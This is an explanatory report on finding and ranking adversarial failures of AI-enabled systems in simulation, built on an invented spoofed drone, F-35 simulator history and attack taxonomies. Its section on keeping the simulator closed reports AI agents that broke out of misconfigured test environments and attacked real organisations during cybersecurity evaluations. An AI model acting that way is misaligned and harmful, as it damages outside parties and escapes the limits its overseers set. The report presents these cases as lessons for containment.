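# Finding and prioritising adversarial failures in simulation when validating AI-enabled systems

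## What is validated, and what makes a failure adversarial

An AI-enabled system uses a learned model for at least one function, such as perception or planning. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from hand-written rules. Drones, cars and aircraft increasingly carry such models, and testers need to find out how these machines fail before anyone relies on them. This work is part of validation, the process of establishing that a system is fit for its intended use. Much of it takes place in simulators, where a crash does no physical damage and testers can use an algorithm to search for the conditions that the system handles worst.

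AI-enabled systems need special treatment in validation because they contain learned models. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) excludes systems whose only AI is hand-written rules, because ordinary software testing already covers them.

The system under test is whatever the test examines, which may be a whole drone or only the network that interprets its camera images. A scenario describes the surroundings, other actors and events that the system meets during one run. A disturbance is anything the tester may vary to make the task harder, such as wind, sensor noise or a false signal. The operating domain is the range of conditions in which the system has to work. If that range ends at a certain wind speed, a crash in stronger wind does not count against the design.

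*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a failure as any violation of the system's specification. It focuses on safety properties, which state that some bad event will not happen. A single run in which the event happens disproves such a property, but a run without it gives little evidence that the property holds. The property usually covers both the system and its environment, because events such as collisions depend on both.

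### The example drone

A hypothetical drone, with invented figures, illustrates these terms. It inspects a power line from 15 m away and fails if it comes within 5 m of the line. It estimates its position from satellite signals and a camera. For 30 seconds, a spoofer, a transmitter that imitates the satellites, shifts the drone's apparent position away from the line. The flight controller corrects for this false movement, so the drone drifts towards the line at *d* metres a second.

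The drone also has an alarm that triggers if the satellite position and the camera position diverge faster than 0.8 m/s. The drone then immediately rejects the satellite signal and holds its distance using only the camera. At slower rates, the controller keeps using the satellite signal.

The drone can lose 10 m before it fails. If the alarm stays silent and the drone has not hit the line, its distance after 30 seconds is 15 − 30*d* metres, which falls below 5 m when *d* exceeds 10/30, or about 0.33.

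| Drift *d* (m/s) | Alarm | Closest distance to the line | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | silent | 9 m | pass |
| 0.4 | silent | 3 m | failure |
| 0.6 | silent | 0 m (collision after 25 s) | failure |
| 1.0 | rejects the satellite signal | about 15 m | pass |

So the drone fails for *d* between about 0.33 and 0.8, and a stronger disturbance than that is harmless.

The failure band also shows the difference between validation and verification, which is the check that a system meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires the alarm to act on any divergence faster than 0.8 m/s. Engineers test the alarm and find that it stays silent at 0.79 m/s and goes off at 0.81 m/s. They have verified the alarm, but the drone still flies into the line at 0.6 m/s because the specified threshold is too high. Validation should reveal that mistake. The Department of Defense's *Developmental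 Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines validation as assessing a system against the operational need "in the most realistic environment achievable".

"Validation" also has other meanings in related work. People who build simulators validate the simulator by checking how accurately it represents the real world for a given purpose, and people who train models use a "validation set" of data to tune them. A drone team may need to do all of these, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others.

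### Why testers cannot try everything

A real operating domain has dozens of unknowns, whereas the drone example has only one, *d*. The Department of Defense lists temperature, precipitation, sun angle, vegetation, obstacles, wildlife, pedestrians, radio traffic and enemy action among the factors for an autonomous system, and puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. Twelve factors with ten settings each make a trillion combinations, which would take a single computer about 32,000 years to simulate at one run per second.

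According to the same guidebook, powerful computers running simulations faster than real time are expected to examine trillions of scenarios, so that figure alone might not be prohibitive. But a grid of fixed conditions leaves out time. As Corso and colleagues point out, a failure is a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences multiplies with every step. If the wind can take ten strengths and changes once a second, a 30-second flight has 10³⁰ possible wind histories, which is too many for any computer to simulate.

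Engineers have always faced more conditions than they could test, so they sample. The standard method, design of experiments, picks a limited set of test points and interpolates between them. This works well for an aircraft, because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly and testers can use physics to predict where it will not, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns that for most learned models, testers have no theory for predicting where problems will occur. A very small change in input can produce a sharply different output, which is known as brittleness, and unacceptable performance can occur at scattered points throughout the space instead of at its edges. Interpolation then makes the system look more predictable than it is.

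In the drone example, a team that tests *d* at 0, 1 and 2 m/s sees three passes and has no reason to suspect a band of failures between 0 and 1 m/s. That band has a simple cause, since one end of it is a threshold set by a programmer, but a learned model can have such bands without any hand-written threshold.

Testers also can't find these failures by reading the program, because a learned model's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code. The Department of Defense gives the example of a car whose vision model triggers a stop whenever it perceives a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. The source code would not reveal this, and the car would pass any test in which the only red object was a stop sign. Testers therefore often treat the system as a black box, which Corso and colleagues define as a system whose workings are unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly.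 Mathematicians can prove properties of small neural networks from their weights, but according to the same survey, networks with millions of weights are generally too large for that.

Test results also go out of date. Developers retrain models often, and a retrained model may fail where its predecessor did not. Some systems even keep learning in service, so a test result describes the system only as it was when tested. For these systems, the Department of Defense wants regression testing, which repeats old tests after a change, to cover worst-case as well as average performance. It expects most systems with learned components to need separate measurements of the two. Designed experiments may be enough to measure average performance, but for the worst case the Department recommends a sequence of deliberate attempts to provoke failure, in which each result guides the next attempt.

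### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Such attempts are called adversarial testing, but the term is ambiguous. In security work, an adversary is a person or organisation, and an adversarial condition is one that an opponent creates on purpose to make the system fail, as the spoofer does to the drone. In the literature on test algorithms, the adversary is software. Corso and colleagues use the word for whatever chooses the disturbances that make the system violate its safety property. The Stanford AI Lab's introduction to black-box validation uses "the exact goal of the adversary" to mean a choice between three computations. "Adversarial search" is a safer name for this method, because the method works whether or not a real opponent exists.

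Official guidance uses "adversarial" inconsistently. One Department of Defense guidebook recommends "search-based adversarial testing" to find inputs on which a model is undependable, whether or not an enemy is involved. Its glossary, however, defines "adversarial instances" as inputs that someone crafted to fool the model, such as camouflage that confuses image recognition but not a human eye. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems, published seven months later, uses "adversarial testing" to mean simulated enemy forces in one place and systematic probing for any weakness in another.

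Confusing what the search can choose with what is likely to happen does the most damage when someone asks how likely a failure is. Corso and colleagues let the search choose any sequence of disturbances *x* and use a separate model, *p*(*x*), to give the probability of that sequence in the real environment. Testers build the model from expert judgement or data. They can find failures without it, but they need it to look for the most likely failure or estimate the probability of failure.

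In an example from a JuliaCon talk (2025), two aircraft are on a collision course and a controller tries to prevent the collision. A series of unfortunate observation errors can mislead the controller into bad decisions, and the aircraft collide, but no opponent causes the errors. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the collision requires ten consecutive errors in the same direction, each independent of the others and each with a one in twenty chance. Any given stretch of ten observations then has about a one in ten trillion chance of going wrong in this way. A search algorithm may still find the sequence in every one of a thousand attempts, because it is designed to do so. The result, "the controller failed in 100% of adversarial runs", measures how good the search is. Anyone who reads it as a failure rate of any kind, or as though an enemy were choosing the errors, will mistake a very remote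 danger for an urgent one.

The opposite mistake is easy to make with the drone. Suppose its makers log the satellite positioning errors on 10,000 undisturbed flights and never see a steady drift of between 0.33 and 0.8 m/s that lasts for 30 seconds. They put this record into *p*(*x*) and conclude that the failure is very rare. They are right about natural errors, but the estimate is useless for spoofing because the opponent does not draw *d* from their log. Assuming that the opponent picks *d* at random hardly helps. If every value from 0 to 2 m/s were equally likely, about 23% of attacks would succeed, but an opponent who knows the alarm's threshold sets *d* to 0.6 and succeeds every time. How likely this failure is depends on whether anyone wants to bring the drone down, has the equipment and knows about the alarm, none of which can be learned from a log of ordinary flights.

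An algorithm that varies *d* will find the band from 0.33 to 0.8 where the drone fails, whether the drift comes from a spoofer or a faulty receiver. Estimating how often the drone will meet such a drift is a separate task that requires failure statistics for the receiver and a judgement about how people will behave for the spoofer.

### The ladder of test settings

Testers run scenarios in settings that range from cheap and artificial to expensive and real. In the cheapest and most artificial setting, they test the learned model alone. For the drone, they would give the vision network recorded pictures and compare its estimates of distance with the true distances. This is quick, but a bad estimate doesn't change the next picture. The spoofing failure cannot appear in such a test because it consists of a false position that leads to a movement, which changes what the drone senses next.

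To see it, testers need closed-loop simulation, in which the system's actions change its later inputs. In software-in-the-loop testing, the drone's flight software runs on ordinary computers inside a simulated world, often much faster than real time. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical components, such as the satellite receiver or the flight computer, and must run in real time. The Department of Defense describes one version, processor-in-the-loop testing, which runs the software on its target computer to check whether decisions arrive in time. For the drone, this would show whether the alarm acts at once, as the example assumes, or some seconds late.

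On a test range, the complete drone flies in conditions that the test team controls, perhaps past a dummy line. The team can also expose the real drone to simulated threats. At the top level, the people who will operate the system use it in the field, either for its actual job or in a realistic exercise. The US military calls its formal trials at this level operational testing, and the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for them specific to AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

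Each step up the ladder gives more accuracy but allows fewer runs. The Department of Defense observes that methods can cover very many circumstances only by simplifying, while the most accurate tests are too slow and costly to cover many. It advises teams to begin with large batches of tests on isolated components and use the results to choose the few conditions that deserve an expensive test. Teams learn little from conditions in which they already know the system will fail or easily pass. Once a simulator had located the drone's failure band, the team would fly on the range at drifts close to 0.33 and 0.8 m/s, where a small error in the simulator would change the verdict. If the range results then contradicted the simulator (the sim-to-real gap), the cause would usually be a faulty assumption or model in the simpler tests, according to the guidebook.

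Adversarial search belongs mainly in software-in-the-loop testing, because it may need thousands of closed-loop runs, each chosen based on the results of earlier ones. The Department of Defense mentions several tools that automate this search and notes that they all assume an accredited simulated environment, meaning one that an authority has officially accepted for that specific use.

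## Why hostile conditions are easier to create in simulation than in the field

To reproduce the example drone's failure in the field, a team would have to transmit false satellite signals beside a power line and let the aircraft drift into it. That would endanger the drone and the line, and would be illegal in most countries. In a simulator, the team only has to change one number, the drift *d*. Simulation is easier for several reasons, some of which matter much more for one system than for another.

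### Danger, law and the cost of opponents

To learn how a system fails, testers have to let it fail, and a machine that flies or drives may fail by crashing. On a range, they can reduce the danger by stopping a run early or using milder attacks, but then they may never see the failure they are looking for. Cyberattacks pose a similar problem, even when they cause no visible damage. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of US weapons, reported in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2022 that testers could make only limited cyberattacks on real F-35s because the attacks might disrupt the aircraft. It urged the armed services to invest in hardware- and software-in-the-loop simulation, where testers could attack harder.

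Danger is a weaker reason to test in simulation when nobody is on board. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies because AI-enabled and autonomous systems pose a different risk to human life than crewed systems do, even if a failure is still expensive. A team that can afford to lose a few drones could run the spoofing test over an empty field with a dummy line.

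The law would still restrict field tests that interfere with satellite signals. These signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can drown them out or imitate them for everyone nearby. *Jammertest* (2026), a paper co-written by Norway's spectrum regulator, the Norwegian Communications Authority, explains that most countries allow ground transmissions on these frequencies only in very special circumstances, mainly for military exercises. Small jammers are easy to buy online, but using one is illegal in most countries, if not all. These rules do not apply to a simulated signal, because it never leaves the computer.

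A shielded room partly solves this problem. F-35 testers put the aircraft in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves, to look for cyber weaknesses in the equipment that identifies it to friendly forces. A drone team could transmit its false satellite signals in such a room. But the drone can't fly along a power line in there, so the team would have to simulate the flight, making the test a hardware-in-the-loop simulation.

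Cost matters most when there are many opponents. On a range, every jammer or radar needs power, maintenance, a site and usually a crew. Ten jammers, each placed at any of four sites, can be arranged in 4¹⁰, or about a million, layouts. In a simulator, a team changes the layout by editing a file, and an extra jammer adds computing time. On a range, the team might manage a handful of layouts in a week.

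### Control, repetition and secrecy

Field tests can't be repeated exactly, because the wind changes and the satellites move. If the drone hits the dummy line on Monday, engineers change its software overnight, and it passes on Tuesday, the team can't tell whether the repair worked or the wind was more favourable. In a simulator, the team can reuse the random seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random values, so that the old and new software face the same gusts. This requires careful simulator design, because programs that run in parallel can exchange messages in a different order each time.

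Testers also need to measure what happened, such as how close the drone came to the line. The obvious instrument, a satellite receiver, is useless while the team is spoofing satellite signals. At Jammertest, the annual outdoor test that the Norwegian paper describes, the national mapping authority supplies reference positions and the metrology service supplies reference time. F-35 testers have had to discard and reschedule some range trials, partly because the tracking instruments performed poorly. A simulator already holds the true position of everything in it because it uses those positions to compute the next step.

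Disturbances also combine in the field. In the example, a spoofed drift of 0.3 m/s leaves the drone 6 m from the line, which is a pass. If the satellite position wanders by another 0.05 m/s in the same direction, the drone ends 4.5 m away and fails. A team that had set its spoofer to 0.3 m/s would then put the edge of the failure band in the wrong place. The attack itself is also hard to set precisely. *Jammertest* explains that a false signal which smoothly continues the real one starts with a small jump, whose size depends on how well the spoofer's clock matches satellite time. In a simulator, testers can set that jump to zero, hold the wind still and vary *d* alone.

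Secrecy is another reason for military testers to avoid live attacks, because anyone within range can record a radio transmission and study it later. The European Space Agency project page *Testnor GNSS Interference Service* describes equipment that the company Testnor is openly developing to record the interference at Jammertest (GNSS is the general name for satellite positioning systems such as GPS). At a military test, an opponent with similar equipment could learn which signals the other side can produce. The target's reaction can reveal just as much. Someone who watched the example drone reject its satellite signal at 0.81 m/s but not at 0.79 m/s would know how to bring it down. According to the technology site TechSpot, organisers of US military tests restrict information more tightly than Jammertest does, but restricting reports cannot stop an outsider from listening. A simulator transmits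 nothing, so its owners only have to guard the files.

### The exposure problem

Attacks are rare in ordinary use, so testers who wait for them learn very slowly. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect another. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a large *p*, such a clean record would be a remarkable stroke of luck. Statisticians therefore take the value of *p* at which the chance has dropped to 5% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

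(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so even after 100 such trials the rate could still be as high as about 3%. The approximation is less accurate when there are few trials. After ten trials without a failure it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. If one of the *n* trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

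By the same rule, a team needs about 3/*p* trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below *p*. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), the origin of what is now called the mileage argument. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as a trial, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

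That is the easiest version of the task, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, its operators would have to wait for about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. The developers would have retrained the cars' models many times by then.

Ordinary flights are even less help in testing against an opponent, because only trials that include an attack count towards *n*. If none of their 10,000 logged flights failed, the example drone's makers have an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate for ordinary flights, but no bound for spoofed ones, where *n* is zero. To show that fewer than one spoofing attack in 1,000 succeeds, they need 3,000 spoofed flights without a failure. If spoofing occurred on one flight in 10,000, they would have to fly 30 million times to encounter 3,000 attacks. A simulator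 that completes one flight a second could run 3,000 spoofed flights in 50 minutes.

Those runs must be independent, but the repeatability that helps engineers check a repair can produce runs that are not. If a team runs the same simulated flight 3,000 times with the same seed, it has done one trial. If the team always sets *d* to 1.0, the drone passes every run, but the bound of 0.1% holds only for spoofers who make the same poor choice. The bound also applies to the simulated drone, which may differ from the real one. Importance sampling, a method that makes rare events common in the simulator and then corrects the estimate, can reduce the number of runs, but these conditions still apply.

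### The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 is a piloted fighter and has little to do with learned models, but its testers had to simulate a large part of their hostile conditions because they could not create them outdoors. Formal operational testing began in 2018 and had to finish before the Pentagon could decide on full-rate production. On open-air ranges, groups of two, four or eight F-35s flew missions against radar emulators, which transmit like an enemy's air-defence radars.

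The test ranges lacked the newest threats and could not present enough threats at once. Smith's US Navy presentation, *Joint Simulation Environment* (2018), stated that testers could not carry out a significant percentage of the planned test points on them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *JSE*, an official from the simulator project later said that the ranges had neither the density nor the complexity of threats needed to stress the aircraft fully.

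The Joint Simulation Environment, at a naval air station in Maryland, could simulate dense, layered defences with modern threat systems that no open-air range could offer. DOT&E described it in 2020 as a simulator with a human pilot and the F-35's own software in the loop. In September 2023, testers completed 64 trials in it under these conditions: 11 against attacking aircraft, 22 against cruise missiles, and 31 in which the F-35s fought enemy aircraft and attacked ground targets and air defences. These trials made up 42% of the mission trials the test plan required.

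DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to its 2024 annual report calls the simulator critical to an adequate test of the F-35. DOT&E had championed the project, so it was not neutral. But GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also said the simulator was meant to replicate complex scenarios that testers could not stage in the real world.

The F-35 simulator was about six years late. In 2015 the programme office took it over from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and planned to finish it in 2017. According to the 2021 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the government team underestimated how much work it would take to integrate the many models and get the simulator accredited, and the completion date slipped by nearly a year every year. In August 2020 the programme office found that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities and could not be used for further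 tests until engineers had fixed it. Outside reviewers concluded in May 2021 that the project needed more money and staff.

The delay also risked higher repair costs, because production continued and any fault the tests revealed would have to be fixed in more finished aircraft. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2022) warned that the Pentagon was on course to buy about a third of all its planned F-35s before the full-rate production decision, and attributed the late decision largely to the simulator. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that over 900 had already been built in September 2023, the month of the simulated trials. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the programme reached full-rate production in March 2024.

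Even then the simulator was unfinished. The 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists 65 remaining deficiencies, some of them in the model of the aircraft, the simulated battlespace and the threats. The programme's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations", and DOT&E judged the tests adequate after assessing how the team had compensated for the deficiencies.

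The project gave testers the opponents they lacked, but it did little about the exposure problem. Real pilots fly in real time, so nobody can run thousands of trials overnight. By the 3/*n* rule, even 64 flawless and independent trials of a single kind of mission would leave an upper bound of about 4.7% on its failure rate. The project's 64 trials covered several kinds of mission, so the bound for each kind would be higher.

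### Software, rights and a model of the threat

The F-35 simulator depended on "F-35 In-A-Box", a digital model of the aircraft that Lockheed Martin supplied. DOT&E reported that licensing issues with this model contributed to delays in updating the simulator for newer versions of the aircraft. A drone team could have the same trouble if it bought its flight computer from a supplier who would not share the software. The team could write its own imitation of the software, but if the imitation had no alarm, or an alarm with a different threshold, the simulated drone's failure band would differ from the real drone's.

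One way round this is to keep the real system and simulate only its surroundings. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to the 2023 annual report describes such a test of Patriot, the US Army's missile defence system. Testers fed simulated targets into real Patriot batteries with their normal crews, and could study how the system performed under simultaneous missile, cyber and electronic attacks. This approach needs no copy of the system, but the runs are again limited to real time.

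Both arrangements need an accurate model of the threat, which is often the hardest part to check. Engineers can validate their model of a drone by flying the drone, but they may never have had access to the opponent's transmitter. If real spoofers can only produce sudden jumps in position, the slow drift in the example could not happen in the field, but if they can produce smoother drifts than the model allows, simulated tests will miss attacks that would work.

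Teams that do most of their testing in software therefore still need field tests. F-35 engineers had to compare the simulator's behaviour with flight-test data before anyone would accredit it. Some later field exercises lacked range instruments, which made their data less useful. The programme had planned to cut flight testing of its upgrades by relying on Lockheed Martin's laboratories and simulators, but DOT&E reported in 2021 that the plan had failed because these could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or the complexity and density of targets.

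CNAS recommends that the Pentagon give its testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, possibly including shared models of adversaries, so that each programme does not have to build its own. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) say in *Software-Defined Defence* that methods proven in civilian industry still need validation under truly adversarial conditions.

### What testers can do outdoors

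Jammertest shows that the legal and physical obstacles to live attacks can sometimes be overcome. Norwegian authorities ran a pilot test in 2021 and have held a full week of tests every September since 2022 on Andøya, an island in the Arctic. Mountains shield the mainland from the transmissions, and the nearest land to the west, the island of Jan Mayen, is about 1,000 km away. The organisers jam aeroplanes, helicopters and fixed-wing drones as these fly instrument approaches to the working airstrip at the local airport.

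The event drew 360 participants from 120 organisations in 2025, according to heise online's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic* (2025). ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* reports that the organisers launched hundreds of jamming and spoofing attacks at the latest edition, in September 2026. The agency's head of engineering for Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, said the conditions there are "impossible to fully replicate in testing facilities".

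One of ESA's trials that week illustrates his point. For two hours, five operational Galileo satellites broadcast a new encrypted signal designed to help receivers reject spoofing, and receivers on the ground used it to find their position. Engineers could have imitated that signal in a laboratory, but they would have learned nothing about whether the satellites transmit it properly.

The event also shows why field tests cannot replace a simulator. A team that finds a weakness may have to wait a year to test its repair against the same attacks. ESA brought prototype monitoring stations to Andøya in 2025 and returned with upgraded versions in 2026, whereas a simulator team could have repeated the test the same evening. Outdoor testing is also expensive. Some participants drive up to 3,000 km, and the organisers estimate, from a rough count of working hours, that participants bear 40 to 60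 euros of cost for every euro the organisers spend, a ratio they present as a measure of the event's benefit.

Nobody can infer a failure rate from the Jammertest results either. In ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*, the head of the event says the goal is to knock out every receiver at some point during the week. That is a good way to find weaknesses, but it means that how often a receiver fails depends on which attacks the organisers chose. The organisers also don't collect information about participants' vulnerabilities and rely on participants to publish it, so an embarrassing failure may never become public.

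Testnor's recordings could bring some of the realism of field tests into the laboratory. But a recording captures the signal as it arrived at one antenna on one path. When the example drone drifts off that path, the recorded signal doesn't change as a simulated one would, so the test is no longer properly closed-loop.

### Keeping the simulator closed

A simulator protects people and equipment only while nothing inside it can act on the outside world. In 2026, two AI companies disclosed that models in their test environments had been able to do so. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face,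 which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

An algorithm that only picks a value of *d* cannot do anything similar. The risk grows when testers let an AI agent choose and carry out the attacks, or when the system under test can send messages. The drone's flight software might hold a working password for the operator's fleet server, in which case a simulated emergency could ground real aircraft. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a badly shielded transmitter could spoof receivers outside the building. Testers can reduce these risks by removing real passwords, cutting every network connection the test does not need, and measuring whether any signal escapes.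 They should do this before the first hostile run and again whenever someone changes the set-up, because Anthropic's evaluations went wrong through misconfiguration.

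## Turning a threat into conditions a simulator can run

A simulator can't run a threat as vague as "someone might spoof the drone." The team first has to decide what could go wrong, who the opponent is, which numbers describe the attack, and where it enters the simulated system.

### Listing what could go wrong

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a list of components and their functions. For each component, engineers record in a table how it could fail, why, what the failure would do to the whole machine and how anyone would notice. They usually add ratings to show which rows need attention first. In FMEA, a "failure mode" is one way a part can fail. Testers also use the term for a group of failures that share a cause and that a single repair would remove.

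For the example drone, one row might record that interference makes the satellite receiver report a false position, that the drone then leaves its path, and that the alarm detects this. The row is reassuring because it lists an alarm, but the table has no entry for how slowly the false position would have to move to avoid triggering the alarm.

FMEA suits parts that break, but a learned model can give a wrong answer when nothing in it is broken. The drone's vision network does the same arithmetic on every picture, including the ones where it misjudges the distance. An engineer can add a row for "reports the wrong distance", but the row won't show which pictures cause the error, which a tester needs to know. FMEA also usually considers one fault at a time.

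System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works down from losses and treats safety as a control problem. The Department of Defense describes four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that lead to them. For the drone, the loss is damage to the power line, and the hazardous state is being less than 5 m from it. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows the commands and feedback between parts of the system. Third, they use four categories to identify how each command could be unsafe. Fourth, they look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe command.

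| How a command can be unsafe | Example for the drone |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody gives it | The alarm does not reject the satellite signal during an attack |
| Something gives it when it should not | The controller steers towards the line although the drone is already 15 m away |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The alarm rejects the signal after the drone has already lost 10 m |
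| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The drone returns to the satellite signal while the spoofer is still transmitting |

A team that asks why the alarm might not reject a false signal will soon think of a drift too slow to trigger it. STPA can therefore lead the team to the example's failure before they run a simulation, but it can't determine where the failure band begins and ends.

The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas in which experts applied STPA to a real uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the experts found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Some of the issues concerned people as much as the network. For instance, the procedures for handing control between the human and the software were sometimes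 ambiguous.

According to the same guidebook, however, the quality of STPA results can vary widely with the skill of the analysts, and the method does not directly produce probabilities or severities. Causes are also hard to identify when a component is learned. The analysts can write that the vision network reports 15 m when the true distance is 6 m, but often the only cause they can give is that the network misread the picture.

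Security threat analysis starts from the opponent. Analysts use a map of how data moves through the system, a list of what is worth protecting and a set of assumed attackers to produce a list of attack paths. One path might be to steal an operator's password, log in to the fleet server and then send the drone a false route. Analysts look for these paths along the attack surface, the points where an opponent can enter the system, affect it or extract data from it.

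For a learned component, that surface includes the physical environment. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, points out that an opponent can make a model misclassify an object by altering the environment, without going through the traditional attack surface. Someone could do this by sticking a printed pattern on a pylon. An attacker could also have tampered with the training data long before the flight. A threat analysis that covers only networks and software will miss both attacks. The National Academies nevertheless caution that ordinary cyberattacks may be a larger risk than these newer ones, so a drone team should keep stolen passwords on its list of threats.

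### Describing the opponent

An attack path does not specify how capable the opponent is. Public taxonomies of attacks on machine learning give teams standard terms for describing this. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, from the US standards institute NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the opponent's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by whether the attack happens during training or after deployment.

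NIST distinguishes three goals for attacks on models that classify or predict. In an availability breakdown, the opponent stops others from using the system reliably. In an integrity violation, the opponent makes the system produce wrong results that suit the opponent. In a privacy compromise, the opponent extracts information about the model or its training data.

The taxonomy divides an opponent's access into six capabilities: controlling some of the training data, the labels on that data, the model's parameters, its source code or the inputs it receives in service, and sending the model queries and seeing the answers. Someone standing beside a power line controls only some of the inputs, but if the drone is on sale, the same person can buy one and query it at home. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit research organisation, notes that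 an opponent may verify an attack once and then use it against many devices running copies of the same model.

An opponent's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, meaning everything, to black-box, meaning little or nothing about its workings. Gray-box covers everything in between. These terms describe what the opponent knows, so a tester who has the source code may still want to find out what a black-box opponent could do.

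Experts differ in emphasis on how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and justifies white-box ones as a test against the worst case. The National Academies complain that existing research considers attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and they think such attacks are unlikely to be practical against a well-protected military system. But they warn that an opponent can develop an attack on a more accessible model and transfer it to the target. A team that rules out white-box attacks because its model is secret is therefore taking a risk. It makes more sense to test first as if the attacker had full knowledge and, if the system fails, to find out how little an opponent would need to know. For example, the spoofer doesn't need to know the alarm's exact threshold, because any drift in the failure band works.

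Real opponents often use crude methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 that attackers had altered to fool the model. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation algorithms. ATLAS release 2026.07 likewise gives manual modification of inputs the maturity label "Realized", but labels optimisation with full access to the model only "Demonstrated". A test list of only mathematically optimised attacks would leave out the ones that people have actually used.

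Teams should also record which edition of a catalogue they used. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that one recent phase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

NIST's scheme has no separate heading for resources, so a drone team has to add one. It also leaves conventional attacks on the surrounding platform to other taxonomies. Satellite spoofing therefore fits the scheme awkwardly, because it deceives a radio receiver and exploits a hand-written threshold without necessarily involving a learned model. The team can still use the headings, since each determines part of the simulator's setup.

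| Heading | The drone's spoofer (invented) | What it settles in the simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Bring the drone within 5 m of the line | Which outcome counts as a successful attack |
| Knowledge | Knows that there is an alarm, but not its threshold | What information the simulated opponent may use |
| Access | Can transmit near the line, but cannot log in to anything | Which variables the attack may change |
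| Resources | One person with one transmitter, for a minute at a time | How far each variable may go |

How hard each attack would be to carry out matters again when the team ranks its failures.

### From words to one run

*Structured validation of AI-based systems by virtual testing in simulated test scenarios* (Dahmen, Osterloh and Roßmann, 2023) divides the rest of the work into three levels of scenario. An abstract scenario names the actors, the surroundings, the behaviour and the parameters that may vary. A logical scenario gives each parameter a range and, if needed, a probability distribution. A concrete scenario assigns one value to every parameter, and a program can then turn the scenario into an executable simulation.

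For the drone, the abstract scenario might be "While the drone inspects the line in wind, a spoofer steadily shifts its apparent position away from the line for a while, then stops." The logical scenario has four parameters, again with invented figures.

| Parameter | Range | Reason for the upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Onset | 0 to 120 s after the inspection starts | The inspection lasts 150 s |
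| Drift rate *d* | 0 to 5 m/s | The most the assumed transmitter can produce |
| Duration | 0 to 60 s | The opponent wants to avoid being located |
| Wind towards the line | 0 to 10 m/s | The edge of the operating domain |

Some combinations of values make no sense. An attack that starts after 120 seconds and lasts 60 would outlast the inspection, so the team requires onset plus duration to be at most 150 seconds. Dahmen and colleagues allow parameters to be linked in this way by linear equations and inequalities. In their road traffic example, one vehicle must start faster than another.

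One concrete scenario has an onset of 40 s, a drift of 0.6 m/s, a duration of 20 s and a wind of 4 m/s. In still air the false drift would move the drone 0.6 × 20 = 12 m, leaving it 3 m from the line, which is a failure. The simulator has to compute the effect of the wind. A steady wind may change little, because the controller corrects for movement that its sensors detect, but a gust could push the drone across the 5 m limit. If the gusts are random, the concrete scenario should also include the random seed.

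The original example fixed the attack at 30 seconds. Making duration a parameter lets us examine how long an attack must last to succeed. In still air, a steady attack just below the alarm's threshold needs 10/0.8 = 12.5 seconds to use up the drone's 10 m margin, so a shorter one cannot succeed.

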